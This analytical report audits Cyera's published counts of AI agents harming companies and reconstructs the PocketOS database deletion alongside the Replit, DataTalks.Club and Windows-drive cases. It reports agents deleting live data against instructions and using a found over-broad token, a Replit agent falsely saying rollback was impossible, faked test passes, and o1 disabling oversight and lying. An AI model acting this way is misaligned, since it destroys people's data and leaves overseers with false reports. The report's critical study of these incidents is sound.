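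It is debatable whether a robotaxi is an agent. It carries out a task by taking actions that have obvious physical effects. But it does not run commands on a company's computers or write text, and few readers of a report on company AI agents would be thinking of robotaxis. A case about a stalled taxi does not help someone who uses the count to decide how to supervise coding agents.

Whether the event belongs in the count depends more on its cause. An automated message in one car cited a "network issue", according to Jiemian News. Industry analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that a fault in the cars' link to the cloud, or in the driving software, had set off a "safe stop". Caixin Global (2026) also describes a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. If the network failed and each car then stopped as its designers intended, the AI made no bad decision. The designers had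 planned for one car in trouble, but perhaps not for a hundred at once. If the driving software itself failed, the case for including the event is much stronger. *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that nobody had confirmed the cause by 29 April. An attack was therefore unlikely but had not been ruled out.

Baidu suffered harm, as did its passengers. Alvarez reports that the authorities suspended its service in Wuhan during the investigation and stopped issuing new permits for such vehicles across China. The loss may therefore be large enough to meet the harm test, but the case may still fail the test because of what caused the loss.

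The plural "freezes" suggests Cyera counted more than one event. AP mentions another candidate, from December 2025, when many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in San Francisco because of an external trigger, a power cut.

OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) labels the event an "incident" because the taxis are AI systems and their stopping disrupted the city. That is a reasonable basis for including it in a public monitor that collects AI incidents of every kind. To count it as harm by a company's own agent, a researcher also has to ask what made the cars stop, and in May 2026 the public record did not firmly establish the cause.

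### When the victim is one user

Several of Cyera's examples are complaints on GitHub that, unlike the larger stories, may not involve a company.

In issue 46947, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position on the trading platform Bitget. According to Halamish and Tokarev, the agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, nearly all the USDT available in the user's spot wallet, to their futures wallet. USDT is a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar, so the sum was about $1,446. A spot wallet holds coins the user owns, while a futures wallet holds money that backs bets on future prices.

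The agent clearly acted and went beyond its instructions, but the money still belonged to the same person. Moving the money to a futures wallet put it at more risk, since a losing bet can use up what is in the wallet, but Halamish and Tokarev describe no loss. They also mention no employer, client or business. The account could belong to a trading firm, but the description reads like one person managing their own savings.

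The complaint about the unrequested project on Google's cloud, issue 37155, has the same two weaknesses. Halamish and Tokarev do not mention a charge, and an empty project may cost nothing. They also do not establish whether the user was at work, since the "developer environments" they refer to could mean a bank's engineering department or a student's laptop.

A case belongs in the count only if a company suffered the harm, however serious the harm was. In issue 41708, a user left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes and reported that it had deleted large parts of a Windows drive, including personal profiles and project files. The loss was serious, but whether a company suffered it depends on whose computer it was.

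One reason to still include such reports is that the same agent, with the same permissions, could do the same thing to a company. A security team would be foolish to ignore a warning just because it came from a hobbyist. This may be what Cyera means by "enterprise-relevant". Cases that are relevant to companies but didn't happen to one can belong in a list of lessons, but they don't support the Russian headline's claim in October that agents harmed companies 188 times.

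### Strict and loose readings of the total

The table applies the four tests to the main cases. "Unclear" means that the public accounts do not settle the point.

| Case | An agent acted | The company's own | No attacker | Its action harmed the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AWS outage, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, together with a role that was too broad |
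| Sears records | No | Chatbot yes, databases unclear | Unclear | No, unprotected storage exposed the files |
| Claude Code source code | No sign of one | Yes, as a product | Yes | No, Anthropic blames human error |
| GPT-5 trading agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if an accepted loss counts |
| Wuhan robotaxis | Only if driving software counts | Yes | Probably | Baidu suffered harm, cause unclear |
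| Issue 46947, wallet transfer | Yes | The user's own, company unclear | Yes | No loss described |
| Issue 37155, cloud project | Yes | The user's own, company unclear | Yes | No loss described |

On a strict reading, a case counts only if public evidence supports all four answers. PocketOS and the AWS outage would stay in the count, and the other six would be removed, at least until more was known about them. On a loose reading, a case counts if an AI system played some part in a mishap and there is no known attacker, so all eight would stay.

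A strict reading would therefore lower Cyera's totals. These examples can't show by how much, because Halamish and Tokarev picked them to illustrate their argument rather than at random. They may have chosen the most striking stories and left out hundreds of plainer ones that fit better. It is also unclear which total would fall, because they do not say which of their examples are among the 188. A report like the one about the cloud project might be part of the 344 only, in which case removing it would not change the 188.

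The reduction would probably affect some kinds of harm more than others. When a coding agent runs a command that wipes a database, there is little doubt that an agent acted or what its action did, so most deletions should stay in the count, except those on private computers. Cases of exposed data and stopped services depend more often on storage, networks and people, so more of them are likely to be removed.

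A loose reading would include the other three losing models in Nof1's contest, the power cut that stopped Waymo's cars and the bad advice behind the crash of Amazon's shopping site. If Cyera has not already counted these, the totals could be higher than Cyera's. A company that wants to hear about every mishap involving AI may prefer the larger number, but one deciding what to let its own agents do needs the strict count.

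## Sorting the harms and checking the totals

The mix of harms in Cyera's count determines how much a stricter definition would reduce it. Halamish and Tokarev sort their cases into three classes, ordered from low to severe immediate impact, and split the largest class into four subclasses. A guardrail, in the first row, is any rule or technical limit that should keep an agent from certain actions.

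| Class | Cases | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and guardrail failures | 59 | An agent had no access limits, got round them, or used a developer's wider permissions | Claude Code moved about $1,446 between a user's wallets when asked only to close one position |
| Data and secrets exposure | 22 | Sensitive data ended up outside its proper boundary | Claude Code displayed secret keys from files that nobody meant to share |
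| Real-world damage | 137 | A system broke, money went missing, or an agent acted in a user's name without authority | See the four kinds below |
| – Deletion | 65 | An agent deleted or wiped data, code or cloud resources | The PocketOS database |
| – Service disruption | 30 | An agent's action took a system offline | The AWS outage |
| – Hidden corruption | 23 | Damage that nobody sees at once | An agent fakes passing tests, which hide broken code |
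| – Financial harm | 19 | Money lost or wasted | A coding agent that kept retrying spent $4,200 in three hours |

### Cases that fit more than one class

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) distinguishes classifying incidents by cause from classifying them by the harm they caused. Cyera's scheme mixes the two. "Access and guardrail failures" describes how an agent came to do something it shouldn't have, while the other classes describe the result, so one event can easily fit both that class and another.

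PocketOS fits three of the groups. The agent deleted the database, and car-rental businesses that relied on it could not operate normally while the company recovered. The agent also broke its safety instructions. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes a message, published by PocketOS's founder, in which the agent admitted that it had "violated every principle I was given".

Halamish and Tokarev place the AWS outage in two different groups. They use it as an example of deletion in their shorter text and list it under service disruption in the longer one. Both choices make sense, since the agent deleted an environment and customers lost a service as a result.

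The wallet transfer is harder to explain. Halamish and Tokarev discuss it under access failures, but their definition of real-world damage includes unauthorised actions in a user's name, which is what the user complained about. The four kinds of damage, however, cover such an action only if it also deleted something, stopped a service, corrupted data or cost money.

Overwritten files raise a similar problem, because Cyera has no class for them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) sorts 207 incidents and exploits by what the agent did to the files. Overwriting accounts for 44 per cent, deletion for 39 per cent and leaked secrets for 17 per cent. Some agents replaced working code with placeholders, and others cut files to zero bytes. An empty file could count as a deletion, because its contents are gone, or as hidden corruption, because it is still in its folder and looks normal until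 somebody opens it.

A written rule for classifying incidents would help. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives each incident one root cause, choosing the one closest to the agent's decision when a report names several. Two language models from different companies label each incident, and a third settles disagreements. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the label.

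*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) classifies each of its 487 records on several separate questions instead of sorting them all into one list. The questions include who or what acted, how the event became public, and whether anyone suffered real harm. Every record gets one answer to each question, so the totals can be checked. The groups are 380, 69, 36 and 2 when sorted by who or what acted, and 110, 92, 199 and 86 when sorted by how the event became public. Both sets add up to 487. Under such a scheme, PocketOS could be recorded as a deletion, an outage and a guardrail failure and still count as one case.

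Halamish and Tokarev give no rule for cases that fit several classes, so readers have only the totals to go on.

### Adding up the classes

The counts for the four kinds of real-world damage add up correctly to 137 (65 + 30 + 23 + 19). The three main classes add up to 218 (59 + 22 + 137), which is 30 more than the 188 cases of direct harm in live systems and 126 fewer than the 344 company cases. Halamish and Tokarev do not explain how the 218 relates to either number.

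If all the classified cases come from the 344, the published report gives no class for at least 126 of the 344. Overlapping classes cannot explain this gap, because counting a case twice raises the class totals.

Cyera may have started with eight categories and left those cases without a place when it cut the categories to three main classes. MrsBotatoPotato lists eight, including "unauthorized actions" and "sandbox escape" (an agent getting out of its closed environment), which have no class of their own in the report. Such a cut is conjecture, but it would explain why the definition of real-world damage mentions unauthorised actions and none of its four subdivisions does.

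Overlap could explain the gap to 188. If the three classes contained 188 different cases and 30 of those appeared in two classes, the class totals would come to 218. The examples above show how easily this could happen. But Halamish and Tokarev define the 188 by where the harm occurred and never describe it as the number of cases they classified. The counts for the four kinds of damage also add up to exactly 137, which suggests that they counted each case only once, at least within that class.

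Leaving out the 30 service disruptions also gives 188. MrsBotatoPotato's list of eight has no category for disruptions either, so an earlier version of the classification may have lacked one, with 188 as the sum of the other groups. If so, Cyera's description of the 188 is wrong, because a service going offline is clearly harm to a live system. The match could also be luck. Leaving out one of the six groups gives six possible totals, from 153 to 199, and an unrelated number between 150 and 200 would match one of them about one time in eight.

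Whichever explanation is right, at least 29 of the 188 cases must be access failures or cases with no published class, because real-world damage and exposures account for at most 137 + 22 = 159. Halamish and Tokarev concede that practitioners may not see access failures as serious when they have no clear impact. So probably not all 188 cases involved a wrecked system.

### Where the text and the chart disagree

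Cyera's shorter text includes a bar chart of the real-world damage. The chart's written description gives different figures from the list below it.

| Kind of damage | List | Chart description |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 65 | 69 |
| Service disruption | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

The chart description nevertheless gives the total as 137. The two sets of figures most likely come from different rounds of sorting. The chart has nine fewer cases of financial harm than the list and ten more cases of deletion and hidden corruption combined, so either one case was added or one was counted twice. In the longer text, Halamish and Tokarev refer to "over 137 incidents" in this class, which would fit a total of 138.

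Deletion is the largest group in both versions, so Cyera's main finding holds in both. The figure for financial harm is much less reliable, since one version has nearly twice as many cases as the other.

The report's advice suggests that its definition of financial harm changed. Halamish and Tokarev write that every case of financial harm involved an agent with "no limit and no loop breaker". That fits a program that keeps making paid requests, but it doesn't fit the GPT-5 trading agent they also list, which had a fixed stake and lost most of it through bad trades. If the category once covered only runaway bills, both the claim and the lower figure of 10 would make sense, though nothing in the report confirms this.

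The figures for exposed data also differ. The classification lists 22 cases of "data and secrets exposure", but the section that discusses them refers to "data loss (18 incidents)". In the security trade, "data loss" often means leaked data, as in "data loss prevention", so the 18 incidents were probably exposures rather than deletions.

In the longer text, the sentence containing the 18 starts partway through, with "and data loss", and refers to the smallest "buckets" in the plural, so some words are evidently missing. If they were "secrets exposure (4 incidents)", the two groups would add up to 22 and the mismatch would disappear. This is a reasonable guess, because the class is called "data and secrets exposure". In the shorter text, someone has corrected the grammar, and the 18 now appears alone, as if it were the total for the whole class.

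### Deletions as a share of the cases

Halamish and Tokarev count the 65 deletions within the 137 cases of real-world damage, and they don't say how many of the 137 are also among the 188 harms. Summaries of the report are likely to misstate this as "188 harms, including 65 deletions". RIAMO's headline gives the 188, but its article correctly places the 65 deletions within the 137.

The totals do not require the two groups to overlap, since 188 and 137 add up to 325, which is less than 344. In practice they must share many cases; PocketOS, for example, belongs to both. But some deletions may well fall outside the 188. The user who lost much of a Windows drive may have been working on a private computer rather than a company's live system.

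The share of deletions depends on the total used. The 65 deletions make up 47 per cent of the 137 cases of real-world damage, 30 per cent of the 218 classified cases and 19 per cent of the 344 company cases. In the chart's figures, deletions are exactly half of the real-world damage. Dividing 65 by 188 gives 35 per cent, but that is a true share only if all 65 deletions happened in live systems, which Cyera has not said.

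"Nearly half of the damage was deletion" and "a fifth of the cases were deletions" are therefore both correct, provided the reader knows which cases each covers. A company deciding whether to require confirmation before deletions could use the 47 per cent figure if it cares only about cases with a visible loss. If it also worries about leaks and excessive permissions, the 19 per cent figure is the better guide, though the total used to calculate it includes at least 126 cases whose kind of harm is unknown.

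Kumar and colleagues show how much this choice can matter in a catalogue whose totals do add up. Real harm occurred in 184 of their 487 records (38 per cent). When they kept only generative AI systems in which the agent itself acted, the share fell to 24 per cent (81 of 336). They warn that neither figure measures the risk of using an agent, because both depend on which kinds of event they collected. For example, published demonstrations of security flaws add many records but almost no real harm.

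### Cyera's other count, of June 2026

Eisner published Cyera's count of the "Helpful Agent Problem" on 9 June 2026. Cyera sorted the 219 relevant cases in its random sample of 500 into five classes of its own.

| Class in the June count | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misalignment to destruction | 64 | An agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database after instructions to change nothing |
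| Data exfiltration and leakage | 52 | A startup's browser agent revealed a bidder's identity and price in a confidential merger |
| Unauthorised actions | 38 | A trading agent sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency to a stranger |
| Escape and environment manipulation | 36 | Alibaba's agent ROME, during training, diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency |
| Self-preservation by deception | 29 | OpenAI's model o1 switched off oversight in a test and lied about it |

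These classes add up to 219. Eisner's article gives 64 of 219 as 30 per cent, but it rounds to 29. The other four shares are rounded correctly. With 29, the percentages would total 99, so somebody may have raised the largest share to reach 100.

The June classes can overlap as much as those in the May report. Replit's agent deleted the database, then invented thousands of records, apparently to hide what it had done. Eisner counts the incident under destruction, though it would also fit deception. In the May scheme, it could be a deletion, hidden corruption or a guardrail failure.

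The share of relevant cases was 4.7 per cent in the May count and 44 per cent in the June count. A reader might expect similar shares, because MrsBotatoPotato treats "agent-inflicted damage" and "the helpful agent problem" as two names for the same thing.

Cyera does not say that the 500 came from the 7,246. If they did, and the researchers used the same definition, they should have found about 24 relevant cases, and random variation would rarely have changed that number by more than ten. They found nine times as many. The 64 cases of destruction alone would imply more than 900 in the full collection, but the May report has 65 deletions.

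The longer period cannot explain the difference. Eisner's sample goes back three and a half years, to about the end of 2022, while the May collection starts in September 2023. The extra months came before most AI systems could take actions, so they should have lowered the share.

Duplicate records may explain part of it, but even at five reports per event the May share would rise only to about a quarter.

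The June definition is also broader. Eisner says that all 219 incidents had "meaningful cyber impact", but notes that the o1 test involved no breach of a live system. ROME's cryptocurrency mining used real computing power, but it happened while Alibaba was training the agent. Neither would count as harm in a company's production systems. Escape and deception describe what an agent did, whether or not anyone lost anything, so these two classes could include many more laboratory tests. Even without both classes, 154 cases would remain, or 31 per cent of the sample.

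The most plausible remaining explanation is that the 500 came from a collection already narrowed to AI agents. A random sample from such a collection would contain many relevant cases. If so, the 44 per cent mostly reflects the earlier selection, and a company cannot use it to estimate what proportion of AI incidents its own agents are likely to cause.

The two counts also differ on which harms are common. In May, Cyera reported about three deletions for every data leak. In June, leaks were almost as common as destruction, with 52 cases of leaks and 64 of destruction. The researchers found more than twice as many leaks in June's 500 cases as they had reported from May's 7,246 records.

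Researchers outside Cyera also get very different mixes of harm depending on which events they count. Wang and colleagues count only events in which an agent built on a language model took an action through a tool. Of their 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 (86 per cent) had no attacker. Kumar and colleagues also include attacks on AI systems and harm from people acting on an AI's output. Of their 184 records with real harm, 87 (47 per cent) were safety failures without an attacker. This difference is easier to interpret than Cyera's because both teams publish their rules for including events.

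Cyera returned to the Helpful Agent Problem on 15 July, before launching Agent Guardian. It kept the five classes from June, calling them "patterns", but left out the number of cases in each.

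## Reconstructing a deletion from first command to recovery

Cyera classifies cases by how they ended. To prevent another deletion, a company also needs to know how earlier ones began and what allowed them to continue. Halamish and Tokarev explain this for very few of their 65 deletions. PocketOS is the best case to work through because both the victim and its hosting company, Railway, published detailed accounts.

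Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gave his account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. He blamed Railway and Cursor, and had already contacted lawyers. Railway engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the company's side a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He had customers to reassure, and his post also promotes Railway's own tools for agents. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

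### From a routine task to an empty database

Crane writes that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a "credential mismatch", meaning that a password, key or token did not match what the system expected. The agent decided to delete a volume, a virtual disk that PocketOS rented from Railway, rather than stop and report the problem. Crane does not say whether Cursor's settings required approval before it ran commands, so it is unclear whether anyone could have stopped the agent at this point.

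The agent needed an access token to delete the volume, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service. But the token was valid for everything in PocketOS's Railway account, including deletions.

Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age. The difference matters for blame, but Railway's system accepted the token however the agent had obtained it.

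Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a weaker token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, including one for a single project that customers can restrict further to one environment, such as staging. He concedes that Railway's set-up process did not make the right choice obvious. Each is partly right, since Railway did offer narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab's list includes no ordinary token limited to managing domains.

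According to its later explanation, the agent then assumed that the deletion would affect only staging and did not check whether production used the same volume. There is little other evidence for this step. Such a mistake was possible because the command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which did not show whether the disk held test data or the company's live records.

The agent sent the command to Railway's API, which lets other programs give Railway instructions, and Railway carried it out immediately. If a person had deleted the same volume on Railway's dashboard, the website where customers manage their systems, Railway would have waited 48 hours before destroying anything. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on the API to act at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to notice and stop it.

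The backups disappeared with the volume. Crane quotes a line he had not known about in Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". His newest usable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab says the command also deleted the entries for everything attached to the volume, which made the backups look unavailable. Railway separately keeps "disaster backups" at another site, in case it loses a data centre.

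PocketOS contributed to the damage too. Judging from Crane's own account, it had left a production token where an agent could read it, and it had no recent backup of its own outside Railway. In *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*, a discussion Crane started on the programmers' forum Hacker News as jeremyccrane, several commenters objected that he put all the blame on others.

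### What happened to the data

The three accounts differ most on what PocketOS lost.

| Point | Crane, the day after | Railway, later that week | Cyera, 28 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Valid for everything, with no narrower kind on offer | Valid for the whole account, though narrower kinds existed | Does not mention it |
| Backups | Gone with the volume, except one three months old | Looked unavailable | Deleted |
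| Data | Three months of records gone | All recovered | Some lost for good |
| Time | Over 30 hours without an answer on recovery | Not given | More than two days to recover |

Crane settled most of this on 27 April, when he posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware reported. ITPro also reported the recovery. In the longer of Cyera's two texts, Halamish and Tokarev write that some data was "permanently lost", citing The Guardian. That matches what Crane believed the day after the deletion, but he had corrected it a month before Cyera's report came out.

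Railway's claim that it recovered "all" the data has less support than the recovery itself. Crane confirmed the recovery but did not say that he had compared the restored database with other records. PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old backup in the meantime, so it probably had to merge any new bookings with the recovered ones. Abdelwahab does not explain which copy Railway used. Still, PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full, since nobody has named any data that stayed missing.

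The loss was temporary but serious. On the Saturday morning, car-rental businesses had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote in a post, which Cape Argus (2026) dates to 25 April, that it happened "yesterday afternoon". Live Science, in *I violated every principle I was given*, also gives 24 April. The AI Incident Database's copy of a news article has the impossible date "Friday, April 25", which probably combines the weekday of the deletion with the date of the post.

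PocketOS's system was down for less than 30 hours, though Crane does not say exactly how long. OECD's entry wrongly describes a 30-hour outage. Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then he had already restored the old backup, and his customers were working again with large gaps in their records. PocketOS was without its current data for longer, from Friday afternoon until some time on Monday 27 April. That is between just over two days and three and a half, which agrees with Cyera's "more than two days".

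Railway changed its API within a week. *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deleting a volume through the API is now a soft delete, which hides the data at once but destroys it only after 48 hours. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed the deletion of the backups. The 48-hour wait was still in force in August, when a customer wanted to delete a volume sooner. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's automated support answered that nobody could shorten the wait.

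Railway promised less about tokens. Abdelwahab wrote only that the company would take another look at how customers choose between them. Customers had asked for more. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread started by sungkhum, one customer called the reach of Railway's tokens "pretty dangerous".

### The agent's written "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer, which he called a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken every principle it was given. Many news stories repeated this as the explanation, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warned readers that some of the details came from the chatbot itself.

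A language model writes such an answer from the text it has at that moment, which here would have included its instructions, the commands it had run and Crane's question. An outsider with the same text could write a similar confession without knowing why the model chose the command. A commenter in the jeremyccrane discussion, pierrekin, made this argument and concluded that a model can only construct its reasons afterwards.

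Another commenter objected that models had shown some ability to report on their own internal states in Anthropic's research. But a third commenter quoted a passage from the same research, according to which models fail to show this ability "most of the time". The agent's explanation could therefore be true, but readers can't tell from its wording.

Crane's question may also have affected the answer, because he asked it after a disaster, when an apology was the obvious reply. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* points out that agents run on the same obsequious models as consumer chatbots. When such a model is questioned, its answer may admit more fault than the facts support.

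The safety rule that the agent quotes at length in its confession prohibits destructive "git commands", which change the stored history of a software project. Deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command. The published text therefore does not support the claim that the agent broke every principle, and it gives only weak support to Halamish and Tokarev's statement that the agent "had overridden explicit safety instructions". The deletion may still have gone against the purpose of the rule, and the agent may have had other rules that Crane did not publish.

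Parts of the confession can still help an investigator. The agent wrote that Crane had never asked it to delete anything, which anyone with the conversation could check. A log of its actions would show whether it had opened Railway's documentation. The guess about staging is harder to check because such a log would not record it. Notes the model wrote before sending the command would be better evidence, though such notes do not always reflect what determined a model's choice. Crane published neither the notes nor the full log.

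Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, took the agent's confession at face value, telling ITPro that it was "revealing". He also called the event a failure of access control. That conclusion holds even if everything the agent wrote is wrong, because Crane and Railway agree on what the token could do.

### Replit, DataTalks.Club and a Windows drive

In July 2025 an agent gave its user a false account that could have led him to lose his data. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent builds programs from written requests. He had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

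When Lemkin asked whether he could go back to an earlier version, the agent told him he could not because it had destroyed every version of the database. He later found that the rollback worked, as his posts in LatestLY show. The Stack noted that Replit's own introductory guide already described a rollback that includes database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data he could recover.

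The freeze was only an instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted production data, and said the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases. Until then, the agent could reach the production database while building and testing, much as PocketOS's agent could reach production from staging.

Eisner's version of this case, in which the agent invented records after the deletion, may have the order wrong. Lemkin complained of fake data and fake reports on 17 July, the eighth day of his test, according to TechTarget. He discovered the deletion on the ninth day, Tom's Hardware reported. At least some of the invented data therefore came before the deletion, unless the database had already been missing for a day without his noticing. The order matters because records invented after a deletion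 look like an attempt to hide it, while records invented earlier are a separate fault.

The DataTalks.Club deletion involved more human decisions. Alexey Grigorev runs this community for people learning to work with data. His article *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata, dates the deletion to about 11 p.m. on 26 February 2026. Dates in March refer to the article and the news coverage that followed.

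Grigorev was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the existing systems and began to build a second set. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

Meanwhile Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old file replaced the new one. Terraform's list now described the live course platform instead of the duplicates. The agent then suggested running "terraform destroy", which removes everything on the list, because this would be simpler than deleting the duplicates one at a time. Grigorev thought this made sense and let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students'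 work, along with the network and servers around it.

Fortune attributed the deletion to a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the missing file alone would not have destroyed the platform, because Terraform had no record of the platform. The deletion happened only because the old file also arrived at the wrong moment and a person accepted a command whose effect had changed.

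The automatic backups disappeared too. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support from AWS, whose staff found a copy he could not see in his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

Far less is known about Claude Code issue 41708, a complaint that the agent deleted much of a Windows drive while the user was away for about 40 minutes. Halamish and Tokarev do not give the task, the command or the approval settings, or say whether the user recovered the files.

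Without the command, we cannot tell whether the agent chose to delete the drive or made an error while deleting something else. *Agent wiped D*, a complaint on Cursor's user forum, shows how such an error can happen. A user asked the agent to delete some downloaded files, but the deletion failed because one of them was still in use. The agent tried again with misplaced quotation marks around the folder's address, and Windows applied the command to the entire D: drive. This user had asked for a deletion, whereas nobody at PocketOS had.

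Users can also blame the wrong program. One person reported that Claude Code kept destroying unsaved changes to a project, but later traced the problem to a tool they had built. Nothing suggests that this happened in issue 41708, but a log of the commands would rule it out.

### What the deletions have in common

Halamish and Tokarev say that almost all of the 65 deletions combined command-line or repository access with the lack of a confirmation step, but they give no exact number, so a reader can check the claim only against individual cases.

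The first half of the claim fits all four cases reasonably well. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club used a command line, and whatever wiped the Windows drive most likely did too. Replit's agent worked inside a platform that gave it access to both the code and the database. But this half is not very informative, because an agent that cannot run commands or change files has hardly any way to delete something, and coding agents that finish their work without trouble have the same access.

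The second half of Cyera's claim is more informative, but the cases fit it less well. Railway had no confirmation step in the PocketOS case, but it is unknown whether Cursor asked for approval before sending the command. At Replit, the agent proceeded without Lemkin's approval, although he had told it not to. That case fits the claim only if a confirmation step means a technical block and an instruction does not count.

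DataTalks.Club is harder to classify. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he was running Claude Code in a mode that skips requests for permission. That matches Cyera's pattern exactly, but he also says he saw the suggestion to destroy everything and agreed with it. He would therefore have approved a simple permission request. He would have learned something new only if the request had named the live database.

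In issue 41708, the agent went on deleting files during 40 minutes when no user was present. This suggests that no confirmation step was working, because an agent that had to wait for approval would have stopped. However, the user could have approved that type of command earlier in the session.

There may also be real exceptions. In *Cursor Deleted my D Drive*, a user of a January 2026 version reports losing most of a drive while file-deletion protection was switched on. If that is accurate, a safeguard existed and failed. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, the reply to a user who had lost data asks whether the delete command had appeared for approval or had run by itself. Even people diagnosing a case often have to ask for this detail, so Cyera probably could not establish it for nearly every deletion from public records. The AWS outage poses the same problem, since Amazon says that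 its agent asks for authorisation by default.

Even if Halamish and Tokarev are right about every case, the pattern would not show how much a confirmation step helps. If nine in ten coding sessions ran without one, about nine in ten deletions would lack one even if confirmation steps made no difference. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar sessions with and without the step, which the count does not do. There is still good reason to expect a benefit, because a pause gives a person the chance to refuse.

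In the three cases with named victims, at PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club, the agent could also reach live data while doing work that wasn't supposed to touch it. It had access through a token at PocketOS, a database connection at Replit and Grigorev's state file at DataTalks.Club. Each victim at first had reason to think that data was gone for good. PocketOS appeared to have lost its last three months of records, and the whole database appeared lost in the other two cases, but all of this data was recovered.

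The recoveries in the best-documented cases contradict Cyera's statement that the damage is "usually irreversible", but those cases may not be typical. Replit had kept earlier versions, and Railway and AWS held copies that their customers could not see, whereas someone who loses a drive on their own computer may have no such copy. In the Cursor complaint about the D: drive, the deleted folders did not appear in the Recycle Bin. Recovery also took luck and days of work. But anyone who classifies a deletion from the first day's news is likely to record a permanent loss, as Cyera did for PocketOS in its longer text.

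### The facts a reconstruction needs

The table lists what an investigator should establish about any deletion, where the best evidence usually is, and how much is public about PocketOS.

| Fact | Best evidence | Public for PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the rules the agent had | The full session log | A short summary and parts of the rules |
| The exact command, its target and its time | The hosting company's log of requests | Command yes, exact time no |
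| What the agent wrote before it acted | The session log | No, only its later explanation |
| Approval settings, and what a person approved | The agent's settings and log | Nothing about Cursor's settings |
| The token's purpose, reach and location | The hosting company's token records | Yes |
| How staging and production were separated | The system's configuration | Unclear whether they shared the volume |
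| Whether the deletion took effect at once | The hosting company's documentation and logs | Yes |
| Where the backups were and which survived | Tests by the victim and the hosting company | Partly, since Railway does not name the copy it used |
| When service returned, and when current data did | Both companies' logs | Only the date of the data's recovery |
| What stayed missing | The victim's own check after recovery | Railway says nothing did, and Crane has published no check |

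## Explaining why agents take destructive steps

Halamish and Tokarev offer one explanation for their whole dataset. Before running a command, an engineer considers whether anyone can undo it, whether it could take production down, whether the cost is acceptable and who else relies on the system. They argue that an agent has only its task. If deleting something is the fastest way to finish, the agent deletes it, and it may repeat the action hundreds of times before a person notices the first one.

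Cyera says this explains why the damage is usually irreversible, why it clusters in coding and infrastructure, and why no case shows any intent. The first two patterns are weak evidence, because an agent that understood the danger and went ahead anyway would also act fast and do most of its damage where it had the most access. The third is weak too, because public accounts rarely include what an agent wrote before it acted.

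The explanation also conflicts with some of Cyera's own cases. Halamish and Tokarev write that agents cross "a line the agent was never told about", but also that the PocketOS agent overrode explicit safety instructions. The Claude Code agent that displayed secret keys had also been told not to. The difference matters to companies because clearer instructions help an agent that didn't know the limit but do much less for one that ignores limits.

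### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

An agent may misjudge what its action will affect, for example by mistaking a live disk for a test disk. It may know a rule and break it. Or the permissions may be wrong, so that any script or person could do the same damage.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misjudged the effect | Its notes from before the action name the wrong target or predict no harm, and naming the target prevents the error | It had identified the target and the effect correctly |
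| The agent knew a rule and broke it | It mentions the rule before acting, works around a block, or hides what it did | Stating the rule is enough to stop it |
| The permissions were wrong | People or scripts with the same access do the same damage about as often | With the same access, one model does much more harm than another |

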